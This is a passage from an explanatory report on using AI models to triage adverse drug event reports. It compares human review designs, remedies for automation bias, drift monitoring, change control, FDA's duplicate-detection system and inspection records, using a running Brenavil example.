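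The combined result is also lower than we would expect if the pharmacists had caught errors independently of the model. The model alone found 51% of the errors. If the pharmacists had caught 46% of the errors it missed and kept all its correct findings, they would have reached 74% together. They actually reached 61%, which implies that the pharmacists caught only about 20% of the model's misses (*h*) if they kept all its correct findings, or more if they rejected some. Each record contained more than two errors on average, so the pharmacists had far more reason to stay alert than someone reading ordinary e-mails.

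Most evidence from drug safety departments is about how long the work takes. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* (Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and colleagues, 2025) studied three safety officers at Bayer in France, who used the company's internal model to draft letters asking reporters for missing details. An officer reviewed every draft. The average time per case fell from 22.3 minutes for 48 cases without the tool to 17.0 minutes for 74 cases with it. Adjusted for the officer, recipient and number of questions, the saving was 23.3%.

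The article's title calls this a cross-over study, but all the officers worked for nine weeks without the tool and then nine weeks with it. One officer was new to the team and probably became faster with practice. The tool appeared to save inexperienced staff the most time, but ordinary learning would produce the same pattern.

Recipients answered 42% of the letters written without the tool and 36% of those written with it. Benaïche and colleagues conclude that the response rate did not change, but with so few letters, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of 13. The researchers chose not to measure the model's reliability because officers reviewed its drafts, so the study can't show how many errors the model made or how many the officers caught.

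Human review can work well when errors are common and visible. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which people's corrections cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, equivalent to an *h* of about 88%. According to the review, omissions, such as the overnight stay missing from Helen Marsh's case, are especially hard to spot.

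*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, reports a more reassuring result. Using only the doctors' notes, the researchers did little better than chance at identifying which consultations had involved the chatbot. They take this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But these doctors also saw the patients themselves, while a case handler usually has only the message and may see the model's version of it first.

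### Comparing the review designs

The table applies five review designs to the running example. It assumes that each reading takes ten minutes and that reviewers keep all the correct flags. It also assumes that reviewers catch 50% of the model's misses if they see its answer first and 80% if they read the message first, and that a second reviewer catches 40% of the misses the first overlooked. These percentages are invented, and a company would need to measure its own.

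| Design | Readings a year | Hours | Serious cases still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review flagged reports only | 3,400 | 570 | 50 |
| Also review the most uncertain 10% of the rest | 8,060 | 1,340 | 36 |
| Check every output, with the model's answer visible | 50,000 | 8,330 | 25 |
| Also give a second reviewer every report that the model and the first reviewer call non-serious | 96,600 | 16,100 | 15 |
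| Read every message before seeing the model's answer | 50,000 | 8,330 | 10 |

Reviewing only flagged reports takes little work and removes false alarms, but it can't raise recall. Reviewing uncertain reports as well can recover missed cases, but only if the uncertainty score selects them for review and the reviewers recognize them. With the abstention threshold from the earlier example, 28 of the 50 misses are among the referred reports, and a reviewer with an *h* of 50% finds only 14 of those. The harmful outputs in Wu and colleagues' study had all passed the automatic checks, so a physician who reviewed only the outputs stopped by those checks would have found none of the harmful ones.

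A reviewer who checks every output with the model's answer visible can compare each field with the original. This works for catching wrong dates and misspelled drug names, but less well for errors in seriousness, because reviewers tend to confirm a form that is already filled in.

Requiring two reviewers to agree before closing a report as non-serious puts the extra work where an error does most harm. However, Chen and Howe note from earlier research that a second reader tends to miss the same targets as the first, so the rule improves safety but uses reviewers' time inefficiently. Limiting it to priority groups, such as pregnancy reports and new products, would cut most of the extra hours.

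In this table, reading the message first takes as much reviewer time as checking every output and misses fewer cases. The advantage depends on the assumed 80%, which nobody seems to have measured for safety reports. In practice, reading first would take somewhat longer, because the reviewer has to record a judgment and then resolve any disagreement with the model.

In a quicker version, the reviewer reads the message and answers only one question, "Does anything here meet a seriousness criterion?", before seeing the pre-filled form. The company keeps most of the time saved on data entry, and each disagreement between the reviewer's answer and the form points to a possible error by the model or the reviewer.

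### Remedies for inattention and misplaced trust

The best-tested remedy for the low prevalence effect is to plant known targets in the work, as suggested earlier for annotators. Airport security systems already project fake weapons into images of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers added 50 images with a known target to every 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the targets in the ordinary images and raised almost no extra false alarms.

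When students searched for both T and O, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. By analogy, a company that plants only messages containing "admitted to hospital" might make its staff better at finding that phrase but no better at noticing "they wouldn't let her go home". The planted messages should therefore resemble the model's real misses, including its omissions.

Chen and Howe reached a less favourable result when they compared planted targets with double reading at the same workload. They raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, which imitated tumours on mammograms, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell images with a target from those without one was about the same. A safety department might accept the extra false alarms if its physicians were willing to read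 many harmless reports to find one serious case.

Planting enough cases takes a lot of reviewers' time. To raise the share of serious cases among the 46,600 unflagged reports to 2%, a company would need to plant about 900 reports, which would add 150 hours of reading a year. Raising the share to 10%, a level at which people in the experiments still missed many targets, would take about 5,100 reports and 850 hours. The company must also label planted reports so that none of them reaches a regulator as a real case.

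Even a small number of planted model errors is useful for measuring *h*. If reviewers catch 140 of 200, *h* is 70%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 76%. Chen and Howe told participants about the planted targets because they thought a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. A company should be equally open with its staff.

Slowing reviewers down has a poorer record. Becker and colleagues list a forced delay before answering among the measures that failed to eliminate the low prevalence effect, and a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a message and still miss the relevant phrase. Time per case is still a useful warning sign, because someone who approves a 600-word message in 20 seconds has almost certainly not read all of it. A target of 60 approvals an hour leaves one minute for each.

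Highlighting the source text behind each extracted field helps reviewers confirm what the model found more quickly, and the GPT-4 case-intake trial described by CIOMS used this method. It can also draw attention away from what the model missed. If the screen highlights "heart was pounding" and "too dizzy to stand" but not "kept in overnight", the reviewer may read only the first two phrases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a model's decision don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Highlighting the text that the model didn't cite for any field seems more promising, but it has not been tested directly in drug safety.

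Training should cover the model's specific weaknesses as well as general warnings. CIOMS recommends teaching staff where the system's known limitations make human judgment necessary. For the Brenavil inbox, reviewers could spend an hour studying 30 real cases the model missed, grouped by the phrase it overlooked. Experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

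CIOMS also wants safety staff to have the power to challenge the system. The physicians in the automation bias trial were free to reject the AI's advice, so permission alone is evidently not enough. If upgrading a case to serious takes a written justification and confirming the system's classification takes one click, a tired reviewer has a reason to confirm. The procedure can make disagreement easier, for example by letting one reviewer upgrade a case immediately but requiring a second person's approval for a downgrade.

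CIOMS warns that confirmation bias can also lead people to reject a correct answer because they did not expect it. A reviewer who thinks Brenavil is harmless may dismiss a true flag about it. A rule that makes flags harder to downgrade offers some protection.

### Testing the people and the model together

A company can't work out how well the model and staff perform together by testing each separately, as the pharmacist experiment illustrates. CIOMS recommends checking whether people can readily spot the system's errors and whether the whole process does better than a fully manual one. It cites Park and colleagues' validation of a model for screening the safety literature as an example.

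For case intake, the company could randomly assign case handlers to work with or without the model, then have them switch conditions for a new set of messages. Blinded experts would set the reference labels. The company should report missed serious cases, wrongly dismissed flags and time per case, as well as the number of corrections.

The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of messages. CIOMS says a test should account for differences in skill between participants, whose qualifications should match those of the staff who will do the work. Ten volunteers from the project team would probably outperform a contractor's night shift. Testing only three or four people also provides little information about a department of 60, however many messages each participant reads.

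Such a test will usually overestimate *h*, because participants know they are being watched and because the company has to make the model's misses more common than in daily work to include enough of them. Planted errors in routine work give a more realistic figure, so it makes sense to estimate *h* from them and use the experiment to compare designs.

### Full review or selective review

Efficiency is a strong argument against full review when the model's purpose is to spare people from reading. Ball and Dal Pan argue that experts should not do work that a machine does well. In the running example, reviewers who read every unflagged report after seeing the model's answer would read about 1,900 harmless reports for each additional serious case they found. If they read the message before seeing the answer, the figure would fall to about 1,200. A company willing to have its physicians read at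 most 300 harmless reports to find one serious case should reject both options.

A model's misses can cluster, so reading every report on a new medicine may reveal a signal that a review of only the flagged reports would not. For causality work, Ball and Dal Pan similarly suggest using an imperfect filter only where there are many reports of the same drug and event. Losing one report might change the conclusion if there are only four, but rarely does if there are 500.

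Reviewing every output reduces efficiency much less when the model only prepares a draft, because someone has to handle the case anyway. The GPT-4 trial and the Bayer study both reported time savings with a person checking every output.

The value of human review also depends on how hard the answer is to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes how FDA's safety reviewers accepted software that finds duplicates but resisted software that assesses causality. A reviewer can verify a proposed duplicate fairly easily by comparing two reports. There is no such check for causality, and when three experts judged whether the drug was at least a possible cause in each report, all three agreed on only 61% of reports. People also tend to defer more to a machine when its answer is hard to verify, so a reviewer's quick approval provides the least assurance for causality assessments.

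| Task | Suitable review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filing e-mails as enquiries or safety reports | Read all messages on new products; elsewhere, review flagged and uncertain ones | Full reading removes the time saving |
| Merging duplicates | Confirm each proposed merge | Errors are easy to see and hard to reverse |
| Extraction and coding | Check every field that affects seriousness or the deadline; sample the rest | Most other errors do little harm |
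| Seriousness | Answer the question before seeing the model's answer; add a second reviewer for priority groups | A visible "non-serious" discourages a full search |
| Causality | Record an independent judgment first, then compare | A reviewer can't quickly verify the model's rating |
| Narratives and follow-up letters | Edit every draft with the original message open | The person needs to read the case anyway |

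A company that is unsure about seriousness can start by having people read every message, and reduce the review later if the results justify it. In the running example, three months of full review would take about 2,100 hours. With an *h* of 80%, reviewers would find about ten of the model's misses. The company could use these to choose phrases to add to the training and the planted cases, but ten misses would be too few to justify ending full review for deaths, pregnancies or new products.

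## Monitoring the system and controlling model changes

Full human review during the first three months after launch tests the system only on that period's messages and model version. Performance can later decline because the incoming messages or the software change, a problem engineers call drift.

Some reliability problems come from ordinary business events. The company may launch a second migraine tablet without anyone adding its name to the prompt. Patients may start calling Brenavil "brennies", so a search that sends all Brenavil messages to a person misses the ones that use the nickname. A vaccination campaign may bring 20,000 extra harmless messages in a month, and at 95% specificity the model would raise 1,000 false alarms from them, on top of the usual 200 or so. CIOMS warns that a move from medicines to vaccines may require a different model design, not just retraining. MedDRA changes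 every six months, so a code that was right in February can be out of date in March.

A supplier can also change the model without telling anyone. Bryant (2026), in *Leap of fAIth*, warns that a model may appear unchanged when its prompt or version is new. This is a vendor's account of the risk, since Bryant works for ArisGlobal, which sells drug safety software.

### Why monthly counts are weak evidence

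The 1,000 hidden serious cases a year in the running example are about 83 a month. The model misses about four of them at 95% recall and about eight at 90%. Chance alone can produce a similar difference between months. If the company sets an alarm at nine misses a month, it will get a false alarm in about 2% of months while recall is 95%. If recall falls to 90%, the alarm will go off in only 45% of months.

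Even that assumes the company finds every miss, which would require staff to read about 3,900 unflagged reports a month. A more realistic audit of 200 random unflagged reports would find an average of 0.2 misses before the fall, at 95% recall, and 0.4 after it, at 90%. Three audits in a row would find no misses 53% of the time before the fall and 28% of the time after it, so a run of clean audits is weak evidence that recall has not fallen.

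The table compares ways to detect the fall, assuming that readers recognise every serious case. Each alarm limit keeps false alarms to at most 5% of checks.

| Check | Reading time | Expected misses found at 95% and 90% recall | Chance of an alarm at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unflagged reports, one month | 33 hours | 0.2 and 0.4 | 7% |
| 1,000 unflagged reports, one month | 167 hours | 1.1 and 2.1 | 17% |
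| All unflagged reports, one month | 650 hours | 4.2 and 8.3 | 45% |
| 1,000 unflagged reports a month, pooled over six months | 1,000 hours | 6.4 and 12.9 | 63% |
| 200 planted serious cases, one month | Little, once staff have prepared the cases | 10 and 20 | 86% |

Pooling data from several months makes an alarm more likely but delays it. After six months at the lower recall, the model would have missed about 25 more serious cases than it would have at the earlier recall. Planted cases give results faster because the company already knows the correct answers and a program can check the model's output against them. However, they measure recall only on the kinds of message that staff thought to plant.

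### A routine that combines several checks

CIOMS suggests keeping known pairs of inputs and outputs and checking them whenever the system changes. The company should also rerun them every week, because the supplier may change something without the company knowing. Comparing results case by case is more informative than comparing two averages. If an update made no overall difference, each changed result would be as likely to be better as worse, and if ten results changed, all ten would be worse only about once in 1,000 times. Running each case several times before and after the update helps to distinguish a real loss from the model's normal variation.

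Staff can use a fixed set of test cases to detect changes in the model, but not changes in the messages it receives, because a set from last year doesn't include newer terms such as "brennies". They should therefore add planted cases every month that imitate recent messages.

Random audits are still needed to catch failures that nobody anticipated. They should cover reports the model judged non-serious, cases it closed as invalid and e-mails it filed as ordinary enquiries. Follow-up letters provide another check with almost no extra work. When a hospital letter reveals an admission, someone can reread the first message and record a miss if it hinted at it.

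Breaking results down by language, product, reporter and route of arrival can expose a failure that the average hides, but the numbers are small. Forty hidden deaths a year is about three a month, so measuring recall for deaths takes a year of data or planted cases. The share of messages flagged in each group is available daily without labelling. If it drops from 7% to 2% for German messages alone, something has probably broken. A modest loss of recall would barely change this share, because a fall from 95% to 90% would reduce the monthly flags only from about 283 to 279.

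Good results create pressure to reduce human review. In *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?*, Bryant (2026) suggests that the CIOMS report could be read as allowing a company to scale back manual checks after 12 good months, for example by checking only low-confidence extractions. Bryant adds that nobody has formalised this and that regulators would have to accept it. A year may be enough for a field such as the reporter's country, but deaths are too rare for one year's reports to show 99% recall. If the model changed in month eight, the first seven months are also weaker evidence about the current version.

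### FDA's duplicate detector

FDA's duplicate-detection system shows how hard monitoring is at a large scale. By 30 July 2025, it had screened more than 30 million reports and was processing about 8,000 new ones a day. CIOMS describes the system without naming the agency, but *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an entry in the US health department's (HHS) inventory of AI uses, describes FDA applying such an algorithm to all past and incoming FAERS reports.

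The software first discards pairs of reports that are too dissimilar in patient details and other features. It then compares the structured fields and narratives of the remaining pairs and gives each pair two similarity scores. Pairs above a threshold form networks, which the software splits into tightly linked groups of probable duplicates. It picks the most representative report in each group and marks the rest as duplicates, to exclude them from statistical searches for signals. CIOMS does not make clear whether this exclusion was already routine or still planned.

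FDA medical reviewers built a reference set of 2,300 reports to validate the system, which outperformed the agency's existing methods. But people can't check its daily output, and when CIOMS wrote its report, the agency had no solid quality assurance plan. Nobody had investigated how removing duplicates affected the search for signals, and the agency had not fully assigned responsibilities for routine use.

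There is a reasonable case for using the system anyway. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* found that reports of the same case often differ in key fields, and concluded that removing duplicates imperfectly is probably better than leaving them all in. FDA has also published more detail about its system than most others have. A review that Barrett and colleagues cite found 25 papers on duplicate detection, most of which did not detail their methods or performance.

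However, false merges are much easier to monitor than missed serious cases, because every false merge is among the pairs the software has linked. If reviewers checked 100 random links a week and precision fell from 95% to 85%, the expected number of false links would rise from five to 15. An alarm set to go off at ten or more false links would have about a 94% chance of detecting the fall in the first week.

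FDA was considering periodic audits, possibly using a tool in which reviewers already confirm duplicates while studying a particular drug. Those checks would help, but reviewers choose drugs because of a safety question, so the results might not represent other reports. Checking a random sample of reports would avoid this bias.

The need for a quality assurance plan has probably grown since FDA moved the FAERS data into AEMS in March 2026. According to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, the platform also replaces the separate databases for vaccines and for animal drugs and foods. An early version of the duplicate-detection algorithm found very different shares of duplicates among vaccine and biologic reports, so FDA would need to retest the algorithm before using it on a new type of report. The agency doesn't appear to have published a plan since the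 CIOMS report.

### Planning changes before they happen

A locked model stays the same until the company approves a new version. The GPT-4 case-intake trial used one, and its plan called for testing each new version on a sufficiently broad set of cases. Locking prevents unexpected changes by the supplier, but the model will still not recognise a new nickname for Brenavil.

A predetermined change control plan sets out in advance which changes a company will make and how it will test them. FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in medical devices in August 2025, as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the plans let manufacturers make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one.

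Case-intake software normally needs no such application, so a drug company wouldn't gain that benefit. CIOMS still thinks the principles behind such a plan might suit pharmacovigilance. The plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

For the Brenavil inbox, the plan could let staff add product names and everyday phrases to the prompt, as long as the model loses no death or designated event in the fixed cases. It could also allow a new MedDRA version once experts have updated the expected codes. A different model would fall outside the plan and need a full new test. CIOMS wants every change to receive the same rigorous governance as the first release. But staff would probably stop adding nicknames if each one required hundreds of fresh test cases, so it makes sense to scale the testing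 to the change.

CIOMS describes a translation assistant that learns from human corrections at regular intervals. The company recalculates BLEU, which measures similarity to reference translations, with each update. Such scores barely change when a translation omits one phrase, so the human translator who checks every output is a better safeguard.

When a supplier retires a hosted model, the company has to switch even if it isn't ready. The company's contract should guarantee several months' notice and a period in which both models are available. Running both on three months of messages would cover about 12,500 reports, including 250 hidden serious cases, and reviewers could read just the reports on which the models disagree. If the new model alone finds 12 serious cases and the old one alone finds three, the new model finds nine more overall, but reviewers should still check whether the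 three it missed include a death. This comparison can't reveal cases that both models miss, so it doesn't replace a new recall test.

### Stopping the model and repairing the damage

CIOMS points out that, unlike with ordinary software, an immediate fix may not be possible, so the company may need more human review in the meantime. It wants measures ready to disable the system if necessary. Limits agreed in advance make it harder for a busy manager to explain away a bad result. These are illustrative:

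| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model without approval | People read every message until the fixed cases pass |
| An audit finds a missed death | People read every message on that product while staff investigate |
| Six months of audits find 12 misses in 6,000 reports | People read every message on all products |
| The share of flagged messages halves in one language | People read every message in that language |
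| The fixed cases still fail after engineers restore the old version | The company switches the model off |

Returning to full human review requires staff the company may no longer employ. The company receives about 190 reports per working day, and reading them all would take 32 hours, or a full eight hours without a break for each of four people. If it has been reviewing only the flagged reports, it has needed about a third of one person's time. It therefore needs trained staff in other departments or a contractor on call, and it should practise switching to full review. At a 2024 symposium, UK inspectors presented a case in which a dispute between a company and its outsourcing partner had the potential to affect patient safety, and they stressed the need for continuity plans.

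After a fault, the company also has to screen past reports again. If recall fell to 90% six months ago, the model has missed about 50 serious cases among some 23,300 unflagged reports. Rerunning the previous version could recover about 25 of them, but it would miss the other 25 or so. To find those, people would have to read the unflagged reports, starting with those that involve new products or resemble the known misses. The company can't do either if it has deleted the original messages, and it can't rerun a model that the supplier has withdrawn.

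FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), a warning letter to the drug company's US arm, describes a comparable repair, though it doesn't mention AI. A written procedure had allowed staff and contractors to reject cases when the reporter thought the drug was not responsible, including one in which a stroke disabled a patient taking liraglutide. The company discovered the problem itself in 2024, but closed its investigation without confirming that it had submitted all the missed cases. FDA later objected that the company had not supplied every case number and submission date.

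A model that followed this procedure perfectly would also have rejected the stroke case, and auditors who used the procedure as their standard would have marked the rejection correct. Auditors therefore need to check decisions against the law as well as the company's rules.

Novo Nordisk and its contractors also rejected reports for lacking a patient identifier when the source documents contained one. The errors continued after the company changed its call-centre contractor, so replacing a supplier of staff or software doesn't necessarily remove the cause. In another case, a report of suicidal thoughts waited in a medical review queue and reached FDA 58 days after the company received it. Monitoring should therefore include the time from receipt to submission, because a report can be flagged correctly and still not be acted on.

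### Records for an inspection

Public inspection findings on AI in case handling are hard to find and may not exist yet. In a poll at the 2024 symposium, 27% of respondents said their organisations used AI or machine learning in pharmacovigilance, but MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance unravelled* (2024) reported that the agency had yet to inspect such a system. By June 2026, the agency had noticed companies using AI for a different purpose, and MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026) discusses the AI-generated replies they send it after inspections.

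The most relevant US enforcement action concerns drug manufacturing. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* that FDA had criticised Purolea Cosmetics Lab for relying too heavily on AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate quality control. The warning letter was dated 2 April 2026 (Manufacturing Chemist, *FDA issues first cGMP warning letter citing AI misuse in pharmaceutical manufacturing*). The letter is weak evidence of how an inspector would judge case-intake software, although a company that can't explain its AI's output would be in difficulty in either setting.

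CIOMS expects pharmacovigilance inspections to focus increasingly on AI. Based on its advice and on what FDA asked of Novo Nordisk, a company should be able to produce:

- an entry for the AI in the pharmacovigilance system master file, the document that describes a company's safety system in the EU
- a dated log of every model, prompt, threshold and dictionary version
- the test results and the name of the person who approved each change
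- all audit results, including those that found no misses
- for each fault, its cause, the affected cases, their submission dates and evidence that the repair worked

The company doesn't need to record every experiment during development, but CIOMS wants it to document the reasons for any that influenced the final system. MHRA's *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)* says supplier contracts should guarantee access to data, documents and support during an inspection.

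Staff can rehearse for an inspection by picking one closed enquiry, such as Helen Marsh's e-mail, and reconstructing its history. They should be able to find the original message, the date it arrived, the exact system that processed it, the output, and the name of anyone who reviewed it. If they can't, an inspector will have trouble establishing why the company never reported her mother's case.
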